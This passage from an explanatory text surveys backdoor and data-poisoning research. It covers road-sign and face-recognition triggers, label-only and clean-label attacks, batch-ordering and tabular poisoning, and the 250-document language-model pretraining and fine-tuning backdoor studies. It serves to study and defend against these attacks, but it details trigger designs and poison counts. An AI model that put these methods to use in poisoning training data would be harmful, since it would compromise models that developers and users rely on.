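In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that specialised in detecting the trigger, but they found none in the road-sign networks. They attribute this to the stickers appearing at many sizes and angles, so that the network builds its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, they found three groups of neurons (units that each output one number) that were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

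Liu and colleagues tested whether such neurons cause the false answers by removing them. They ran clean images through a backdoored network, ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activity, and deleted the least active first. When they stopped, clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%, while the success rate of the road-sign backdoor had dropped from 98% to 35%, and that of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%. Much of the backdoor was therefore in neurons that clean images hardly activate, which fits Manoj and Blum's account of spare capacity. Backdoors often use separate neurons, but Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts clean and backdoor behaviour in the same neurons, so it survives this kind of pruning.

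Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer kind of image network, which cuts the picture into patches and passes information between them. They looked for the trigger as a direction in the space of all the activations at one layer, rather than in single neurons. To find this direction, they averaged the difference in activations between pairs of images that differed only in the trigger. They then altered the weights so that the network could no longer add anything to the activations along this direction. Across 33 backdoored models, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is much like setting v to zero in the toy spam filter. The method requires knowing the trigger, so it helps to explain a backdoor but not to find one.

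### Retraining for Swedish signs

Developers often take someone else's trained network and retrain only its last layers for their own task. They keep the convolutional layers because these detect shapes that are useful for many tasks. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this retraining. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes.

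The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network derived from an American one without a backdoor. When the signs carried the trigger, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, and the other network's fell to 70.2%. The backdoor lowered accuracy by about nine points beyond the effect of the sticker itself. This attack is much weaker than the original, and the attacker no longer chooses which wrong answer the network gives.

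Gu and colleagues confirmed that the trigger neurons still fired in the Swedish network, although the layers that had turned their activity into a particular answer had been replaced. The sticker still did harm, probably because the trigger neurons are inactive on clean Swedish signs, so retraining does little to adjust the new weights attached to them. Those weights stay near their random starting values, and when the sticker appears, the neurons add noise to the scores.

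If so, amplifying the trigger neurons should do more damage, and it did. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into these neurons before passing the American network on. The Swedish network then scored 71.3% on clean signs and 49.7% on triggered ones with a factor of 10, and 59.4% and 30.8% with a factor of 100. The 25% drop in their paper's abstract comes from an amplified network, while the unaltered one lost about 13 points.

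An attacker would also have to get the model to users. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular collections of ready-made networks. They found 22 model pages without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file. One well-known model did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

A user who retrains every layer could in principle overwrite the trigger neurons as well, but *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor designed for users who do this. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports backdoors that pass to a new network trained to imitate the old one, even when the training images are clean.

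### Adding photographs to a face-recognition training set

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and cannot influence the training procedure. The typical case is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-scanning door to open for the wrong person. The dataset had around 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The model, DeepID, identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly when trained without poisoned data.

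Their narrowest attack used five poisoned images. They took one photograph of a face, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them as the target person. In each of ten trials, the model then identified that photograph, and 20 new noisy copies of it, as the target. Five examples are enough here because the model only has to memorise one picture.

A pair of glasses is a more useful trigger because anyone can wear it. Chen and colleagues digitally pasted purple sunglasses onto photographs of various people and labelled them all as the target. With 57 such images, less than 0.01% of the training set, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model was at least 85% confident, as a security system might require. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, and wearing a different pair of glasses had no effect.

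A person checking the training set might notice 57 people in the same purple sunglasses. To avoid this, the attacker can make the glasses nearly transparent in the poisoned images:

poisoned pixel = α · glasses + (1 − α) · face

With α = 0.2 in training, the glasses are hard to see. The attacker later wears them at full strength, just as the spammer in the toy example could repeat the rare word more often in later spam. Training on 57 faint examples still gave a success rate above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses, but only 7% for large black-framed reading glasses. With 577 poisoned images, the rate exceeded 90% for every pair tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

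Some people in DeepID's training data had far more photographs than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the data. A poisoned image therefore had more influence when fewer other images carried the target's name. If the target has 500 clean photographs, about 9 of the 57 poisoned images are drawn in each pass, compared with about 33 if the target has only 100. This sampling does not take into account who supplied each image, and an attacker gains more influence by impersonating someone with few photographs.

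They also tested a defence that in effect reverses the Swedish experiment. They took VGG-Face, a larger network that others had trained on clean faces, froze its first 37 layers and trained only the last layer on the poisoned set, so the poison could not create new trigger neurons. The five-image attack still worked every time. The purple sunglasses at full strength needed 230 images to exceed 90%, about four times as many as before, but a random pattern blended over the whole picture needed only 11 to reach 99.86%. The frozen layers evidently already responded to that pattern in a way that the last layer could use, so a backdoor can consist solely of new weights on existing features.

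### Real glasses, scarves and traffic cones

Most of these tests used digitally edited images. To test real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing sunglasses and then reading glasses. They tested on one person at a time and trained on the other four, so the test face did not appear in the training data. The poisoned set contained 20 real photographs and up to 180 edited ones, and the researchers found that the attack needed both kinds. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked from every angle for two people, but for the other three they failed from some angles even with 200. The reading glasses did worse, although with 80 poisoned images they worked from at least one angle for each person.

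Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger test with ten volunteers and seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. At a poison fraction of 25%, six of the objects had success rates of at least 98% on one common network, while the earrings reached 69%. The earrings did worse because of their position. Their success rate rose to 99% when the experimenters digitally moved them onto the face, while the rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when they were moved off it.

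Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker must poison 15–25% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues put the figure at a hundredth of a percent. The fractions differ mainly because Chen and colleagues' dataset was more than a thousand times larger. The number of poisoned images is roughly the same in both studies. Wenger and colleagues had only about 430 clean training photographs, so their figure amounts to roughly 75 to 140 poisoned images.

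Wenger and colleagues also found that an attacker doesn't need real photographs to poison a model. Models trained on digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas responded about as well to people actually wearing them. Unlike the yellow square, the physical objects activated much the same neurons as clean faces did. Wenger and colleagues think this is because a network trained on faces already has features for such everyday objects.

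Attacks have been less successful outdoors. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a plain BadNets backdoor failed on pictures re-photographed from different distances, and only an enhanced version worked. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used traffic cones to trigger a backdoor in a system that finds lane markings. The attack succeeded in 57 of 100 photographs from closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation.

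### What each attack required

Of the founding results, only the strengthened Swedish backdoor required control beyond the data, because the attacker edits the weights by hand. The unstrengthened version requires only that the victim start from a backdoored network, however the backdoor got there. Gu and colleagues changed the training settings in some of their digit experiments, but Khan and Abusaqer later planted a similar corner-square backdoor in simpler models through the data alone. For the road signs, Gu and colleagues describe no changes except to the images and labels. Wenger and colleagues used the same method without changing the training procedure, which suggests that an attacker who controlled only the data could have backdoored the road-sign network. That attacker might have needed to poison a lot of data, since Liu and colleagues poisoned half of their training set.

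Chen and colleagues' attacks required only adding a few examples to the training data. In this respect their paper is more worrying than Gu and colleagues', although the latter's stop sign is the better-known example. In all these attacks, the attacker chose the labels as well as the images, but some later attacks do not require choosing the labels.

### One poisoned set for every class

The original attacks have one target per trigger, so using them to control all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, would take 1,000 separate backdoors. At a few hundred poisoned images each, these would take up more than 10% of the dataset. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses triggers that share parts, which greatly reduces the number of poisoned images needed.

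They used a public image classifier as a surrogate and recorded its average internal response to each class. They reduced each response to 30 numbers, then replaced each number with a 1 if it was above the average for all classes and a 0 if it was below. The trigger for a class is its 30-bit code, drawn as a small black-and-white grid in the corner of the picture. Similar classes get similar codes, so a poisoned image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others.

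With 2,000 poisoned images, two per class and 0.16% of the training set, the average success rate over all 1,000 targets was 80.1%. With 5,000 it was 95.5%. Unrelated random grids achieved 0.1% and 2.1% with the same numbers of images, although they reached 100% with 8,000. Schneider and colleagues also put a single poisoned image into each of 100 classes and increased the amount of poison in the other 900. The success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, so protecting only the images of a sensitive class is not enough.

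This backdoor also largely survived further training. When Schneider and colleagues trained the 2,000-image network further on clean pictures equal to 1% of the dataset, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 80.1% to 70.3%. Removing it completely took about 40% of the clean dataset, or some 512,000 pictures, far more than most users could check by hand.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced the easily visible grid with faint noise that a person would hardly notice, designed using a ResNet-18. With two poisoned images per class, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 79.4% on the larger ResNet-50, but only 5.1% on a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently. With eight per class, the rate on the transformer rose to 75.4%, so an attacker who does not know what kind of network the victim will train can make up for much of the drop in success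 by adding more poisoned images.

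## Backdoors planted through labels alone, images alone or the order of the data

The original BadNets attacker altered both the training images and their labels. Later researchers removed one kind of control at a time and found that an attacker can often still plant a backdoor with the control that remains.

### Changing only the labels

It is not obvious that false labels alone could plant a backdoor, because the training inputs never contain the trigger. In the toy spam filter they could not, because clean messages never contain the rare word, so training on them cannot change v, whatever their labels.

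Photographs give the attacker more options because their pixels vary everywhere, so almost any photograph contains a little of a given trigger pattern or its negative. When a linear classifier takes a gradient step, it adds up the training images, each multiplied by the classifier's error on that image. A false label changes that error, so an attacker can look for images that, once mislabelled, add up to something like the trigger.

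Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tried a simple method, relabelling the images whose pixels best matched the trigger. It worked no better than relabelling random images of the class they wanted to attack. Their successful method, FLIP, compares effects on the network's weights instead of comparing pixels.

The attacker first trains a private "expert" network on conventionally poisoned data, with triggers and false labels, and saves its weights θₖ at many points along the way. The victim never receives this network. The attacker then takes two separate gradient steps from the same saved weights. One uses the batch that the expert really saw and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the same batch with the triggers removed and with adjustable labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. These labels are "soft", so an image can be, say, 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker adjusts them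 to minimise

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two end points, relative to the size of the expert's step. If this were zero at every step, training on the untouched images would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly.

A crowd worker can only submit ordinary labels, so the last stage rounds each image's class scores to a single label. For each image, the attacker subtracts the correct class's score from the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. The m images with the largest differences are labeled with that wrong class, and the rest keep the correct label.

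Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The attacker wanted the classifier to label trucks with a trigger as deer. The three triggers were a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and three altered pixels.

| Labels changed | Clean accuracy (wave) | Success, wave | Success, corner patches | Success, three pixels |
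|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With 2% of the labels changed, the wave trigger worked almost every time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. This loss is larger than in most of the earlier attacks, probably because the mislabelled images carry no trigger and so contradict the clean data directly. The attacker also can't use just any trigger, as the three-pixel results show.

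Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the wave result at 3%, with 99.7% success. Their patch trigger reached only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. This may be partly because they used a single nine-pixel patch, whereas Jha and colleagues describe one in every corner.

### Who supplies the labels

Crowd labelling is one of two situations Jha and colleagues give in which an outsider controls the labels but not the images. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled more than 14 million pictures for ImageNet, and anyone can join such a platform. Honest workers make mistakes too, so a few wrong labels attract little attention. However, FLIP picks the 1,000 labels it changes from the whole dataset, and a worker who receives only some of the images would have fewer to choose from.

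The other situation is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". Developers had regarded this as a defence against backdoors. When Jha and colleagues trained a student on clean images with a conventionally backdoored teacher, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. A teacher's outputs on clean images ordinarily contain no information about its trigger. But an attacker who controls those outputs can return FLIP's soft labels without rounding them, and this attack was stronger than the version with ordinary labels.

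A person looking at the altered examples would see the problem at once, since many are pictures of trucks labelled "deer", but they are hard to find among 50,000 examples. Dey and Islam tested a check that counts how many of an image's 20 most similar images carry a different label. For dogs relabelled as cats, the check ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one 55% of the time when similarity was measured using the victim's own poisoned network, barely better than guessing. The figure was 97% with a public image network that had not been trained on the labels.

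Deleting suspicious examples and retraining gave mixed results. For trucks and deer, a related check removed the backdoor by deleting 6% of the training set. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, cut the attack success rate to about 1% but deleted 20% of every class. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived the 6% check, and an attacker who knew how the check worked could choose labels that got past it.

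### Stamping a trigger on correctly labelled images

Mislabelled poison is easier to find when the defender has some trusted data. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) describes a test in which 100 conventional poisoned images were hidden in CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to pick out the 300 training images with the least plausible labels. About 20 of these were poisoned, and their labels were plainly wrong. Mislabelled poison can also be conspicuous in text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of an openly hateful tweet marked as harmless.

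The simplest clean-label attack stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, and it usually fails. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, about 75 stamped images are enough. The network can learn to recognise a correctly labelled bird by its usual features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

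The toy filter shows the same failure. An attacker limited to correct labels would add the rare word to legitimate mail, with x = −1, t = 1 and the true label −1. Each such message adds (−w + v + 1)² to the loss. This term is already zero when w = 1 and v = 0, so v stays at 0 during training.

Now suppose that the attacker can distort the content so that the filter reads x as −1 + h, while a person still sees legitimate mail. With w close to 1, training has to minimise m(v + h)² + λv², which gives v = −mh/(m + λ). Spam with the rare word scores about

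1 − mh/(m + λ),

and gets through when m(h − 1) > λ. At h = 2 the filter reads the content as spam, and the attacker needs just over λ messages, as with false labels. At h = 1.5 the attacker needs twice as many. At h = 1 or below, no number is enough, unless the attacker makes the trigger stronger later. With h = 0.5, λ = 10 and 32 messages, v is −0.38, and spam that repeats the word three times scores −0.14.

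### Making the content harder to learn

Tsipras and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Before adding the trigger, they altered each picture to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier as much as possible within a limit on the total change, which in effect made the picture an adversarial example. The limit corresponds to a typical change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255, and every altered picture they inspected still matched its label.

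With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the ten classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change. Blending each picture towards another class with an image generator worked less well. The paper's explanation is that blended pictures are just blurry, so the network learns to use the trigger only when there is little else to go on, whereas an adversarial picture contains evidence for a wrong class, and the network has to learn that the trigger outweighs it. A little random noise made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker, which fits this explanation.

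The network's loss on the poisoned images was as low as on clean ones when the trigger was present, but stayed high throughout training without it. The network was therefore relying on the trigger to classify these images.

The corner mark in this version was still easy to see. A fainter mark needed about 300 images, but the attacker could use it at full strength after training. Whenever the faint mark worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost always. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, made a mark in one corner nearly useless. When the mark was in all four corners, augmentation strengthened the attack.

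Later researchers put more effort into designing the trigger. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a network to generate a faint trigger for each image and training a surrogate classifier on the poisoned data. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, poisoning 2,500 images, or half of the images in the target class. A plain stamp on correctly labelled images succeeded 5.5% of the time, the method of Tsipras and colleagues 65.7%, and COMBAT 97.7%.

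Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, needed neither a surrogate nor any distortion of the content. They looked for the fixed pattern δ that stands out most from the natural variation of photographs, which means making

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

as large as possible when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in size. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixels vary together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. Take just two of them, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both gives a value of 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other gives 20. Over a whole image, under a simple model of natural smoothness, the best pattern is a checkerboard of single pixels.

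Adding this pattern to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set, gave a success rate of up to 95.72%, although no pixel changed by more than 10 levels out of 255. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, adding it to 520 images gave a success rate of over 83%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to make the content harder to learn if the trigger is easy enough to learn. The toy filter does not show this effect because its squared error on an ordinary legitimate message reaches exactly zero. The usual loss for neural networks never quite reaches zero, so a very distinctive pattern can still reduce it a little.

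*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that existing clean-label methods lose much of their effect on images made by a generator. These attacks are better suited to active learning, where a model selects examples for people to label. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label backdoors to that setting, in which the attacker can't change labels and has to escape the annotators' notice.

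### Making one image stand in for another

An attacker may also want a classifier to misclassify a single, unaltered input, as in the focused attack on SpamBayes. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers using feature collision.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call a particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image p that minimises

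‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

Here f(p) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term makes p resemble the fish in those numbers, the second keeps it looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. A careful annotator correctly labels p "dog". When the developer retrains the final layer, the decision boundary moves to put p on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its numbers are almost the same as p's.

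Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a ready-made network, retraining only its last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the test for 1,099 target photographs, and the network misclassified every one. Average clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They note that the conditions were favourable, because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every label. The attacker also has to know f, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that the collision becomes less reliable when the victim uses a different network.

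One poisoned image was not enough when the developer retrained every layer, because the early layers changed so that the network no longer represented the image as similar to the target, and the decision boundary hardly moved. Shafahi and colleagues instead made 50 poisoned images from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. This made the network label a target bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The success rate was 70% for airplanes that were already hard for the network to recognise. A person who saw all 50 images side by side might notice the faint shape they share.

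### Hiding the trigger until it is used

Feature collision as described changes the answer for one input and involves no trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) turned it into a backdoor by replacing the single target photograph with patched pictures, made by pasting a small coloured patch onto images of the source class, the one the attacker wants misclassified. The patch never appears in the training set. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class, with no pixel more than 16 levels from the original, but the network's internal numbers for it resemble those for a patched source picture.

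To make the attack work on new pictures, the researchers kept changing the source photographs and the patch's position while optimising the poison. At each step, they paired every poisoned image with a patched picture, favouring close matches, and moved the poisoned image nearer to its match.

The researchers added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and retrained the last layer to distinguish two classes. Over ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, accuracy on source pictures with the patch fell to 43.7%, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% for an unpoisoned classifier. A conventional attack with a visible patch and false labels did almost exactly as well, so hiding the trigger barely reduced the attack's success in this setting.

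The attack was weaker in harder settings. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, the model classified 64.6% of patched pictures correctly. When there were 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000. But the poisoned images were hard to remove. In each of the ten experiments, a standard statistical filter discarded 135 images from the poisoned class, and in eight of them it missed all 100 poisoned images.

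### Choosing which clean images the network sees

The attack by Shumailov and colleagues changes no images or labels. Like FLIP, it uses clean images to imitate the gradient of triggered ones, but it searches for a suitable combination of correctly labelled images instead of adjusting the labels as FLIP does.

The attacker builds a poisoned batch containing triggered images with the desired label and computes its gradient. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of clean images, computes the gradient of each, and feeds the network the batch whose gradient is closest to that of the poisoned batch. This changes the weights roughly as the poisoned batch would have.

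Shumailov and colleagues describe this attack as changing the order of the data, but to plant the backdoor, the attacker also repeats some images and leaves others out. Rearranging the data alone lowered accuracy in their experiments. Changing the order of whole batches lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and regrouping the images into new batches lowered it to about 30%.

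To plant the backdoor, the researchers trained a network normally for ten passes through CIFAR-10 and then began inserting chosen batches. With a flag-like trigger, the attack success rate averaged 91% across target classes in the best white-box setting and 68% in the best black-box setting, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points. Clean accuracy in the best white-box setting was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for normal training. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, had success rates of 34% and 18%, compared with about 11% by chance in an unattacked network. Both triggers altered about 30% of the picture, far more than a sticker or a corner mark would.

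The attacker needs a lot of access. They must intercept the data during training and overrule the random sampler. In the white-box version they also need the network's current weights, while in the black-box version they train a surrogate alongside it on the same batches. Each batch the attacker chooses takes about 300 extra gradient computations, which someone might notice on a large job.

An image that appears five times counts five times, so this attack overrides equal weighting rather than relying on it. A developer could catch the repetition by recording which images go into each batch and comparing the record with the intended random order. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where their randomness came from.

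### Backdoors in tables of records

Wrong labels can be harder to spot in tabular data than in images. A reviewer can easily see that a picture of a truck is mislabelled, but can't tell from a person's age, occupation and education whether the label "high income" is true. Changing labels is therefore less likely to expose an attack on tabular data.

Designing the trigger is harder, because a category such as "married" can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts each category into a number based on how often it occurs, with the most common at 0 and the rarest close to 1. It then uses gradient descent on a surrogate model to find one set of changes that pushes any row towards the target class, with a penalty for unusual values. Finally, it rounds the results to real categories and converts the table back to its original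 form. The poisoned rows also receive the target label, so this is not a clean-label attack.

With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. It also worked on XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, even though Tajalli and colleagues had designed the trigger using a neural network. They then submitted five datasets with 2% of the rows poisoned to Google's commercial AutoML service. The resulting models assigned 97% to 100% of triggered rows to the attacker's chosen class, and the service issued no warning.

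These rates may not be due to poisoning alone. The trigger is optimised to push a cleanly trained model towards the target class, so it may partly work as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. In COMBAT, Huynh and colleagues anticipated this problem and penalised triggers that fooled a clean classifier.

Common filters did badly against the poisoned rows. In a table of census records with 520 poisoned rows, one outlier detector flagged 520 rows, none of them poisoned. Another found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones. Retraining after a simulated shift in the data was more promising but unreliable. On the census data, the attack's success rate fell to 19% for one type of network and stayed at 99% for another.

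### What each attacker changed and what a reviewer would see

The success rates below are not directly comparable, because the tasks, triggers and training methods differ.

| Attacker controls | Amount altered | Success rate | What a human reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (Jha and colleagues) | 1,000 of 50,000 labels | 99.4% of triggered trucks | Untouched pictures, some with plainly wrong labels |
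| Images only, content made harder to learn (Tsipras and colleagues) | 75 of 50,000 images | Over 50% for half of the classes | Correct labels, slight distortion and a corner mark |
| Images only, checkerboard trigger (Yang and colleagues) | 20 of 50,000 images | Up to 95.72% | Correct labels and a faint texture |
| Images only, one chosen input (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1 image added to 1,800 | 100% of 1,099 targets, with only the last layer retrained | A normal-looking picture with the correct label |
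| Images only, hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 100 images added to 800 of the target class | About 56% | Normal-looking pictures with correct labels and no trigger |
| Choice and order of clean data (Shumailov and colleagues) | No image or label; the contents of some batches | 91% white-box, 68% black-box, for the better trigger | Nothing in the dataset; repeated images in a record of the batches |
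| Table rows and their labels (Tajalli and colleagues) | 2% of rows | 97–100% on Google AutoML | Plausible values, with false labels that are hard to recognise |

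## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs: the 250-document experiment

The face-recognition attacks needed similar numbers of poisoned photographs, even though these made up very different fractions of the training data. But the attacks also differed in their models, triggers and methods. Repeating one attack on training sets of very different sizes is a better test of whether the count or the fraction matters. The largest such test, published in October 2025, used language models.

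A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Each choice is a classification in which the input is the text so far and the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Nobody has to label the training examples, because the correct class is whichever token comes next in the document. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to minimise the average loss over these examples. A token from a stranger's blog counts as much as one from an encyclopedia, so the question of how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs applies to language models as well as spam filters. A poisoned document supplies a run of examples in which the trigger appears in the input and the attacker has chosen the labels.

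### Seventy-two models

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and ran each of the resulting 24 combinations with three random seeds.

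Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining, although it does little harm. They can detect a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them.

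Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that splits its probability equally among k tokens has a perplexity of k. They gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexities of the text it generated. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

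Anthropic, one of the organisations that ran the experiment, describes the curves for 250 poisoned documents roughly as follows.

| Model size | Training text | Poison as a share of tokens | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 75% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
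| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poison's share of the text fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet 250 documents affected the smallest model least.

The exact threshold is uncertain and may differ from 250. In the two largest models, perplexity jumped after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 documents may have had slightly too few to succeed. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250.

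Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution by clean text. The extra runs on half and double the usual text help to separate the two effects, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The number of poisoned documents needed changed little. This is good evidence that dilution has little effect, but it covers a much narrower range than the 22-fold comparison.

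### Why the amount of clean text mattered so little

In the toy spam filter, the attacker needs either a fixed number or a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, depending on how the penalty scales and whether clean mail ever contains the trigger. Language model pretraining suggests another reason for a fixed number. Training typically passes through the text only once, in batches. A poisoned document in a batch of b documents affects one step of gradient descent, with a weight of about 1/b. More clean text adds steps but doesn't reduce that weight. If clean text never contains the trigger, the other steps may do little to reverse the poisoned document's effect.

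This explanation fits several smaller experiments by Souly and colleagues. They started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it on partly poisoned text. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poison fraction between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned texts the model had seen so far.

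The attack needed more poisoned texts when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and all the texts in a batch contribute to a single step. They expect this to matter little in real attacks, where poisoned texts would be rare in any batch.

They also tested whether more training on clean text makes a model harder to backdoor. They started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and used the same learning rate each time. In all three cases, the backdoor worked well after four batches made up entirely of poisoned text.

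Even when the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same across dataset sizes, it can change with the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. In a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate tested, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

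After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, they always included as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned ones. The extra clean examples were therefore all harmless questions, which do little to train the model against the backdoor.

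The researchers repeated the German-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

To describe the remaining effect of dataset size, they searched for simple formulas that fitted the results. For Llama, with m poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they found

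success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m).

According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required count is nearly constant because it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results. For the Pythia experiments, they found no dependence on n.

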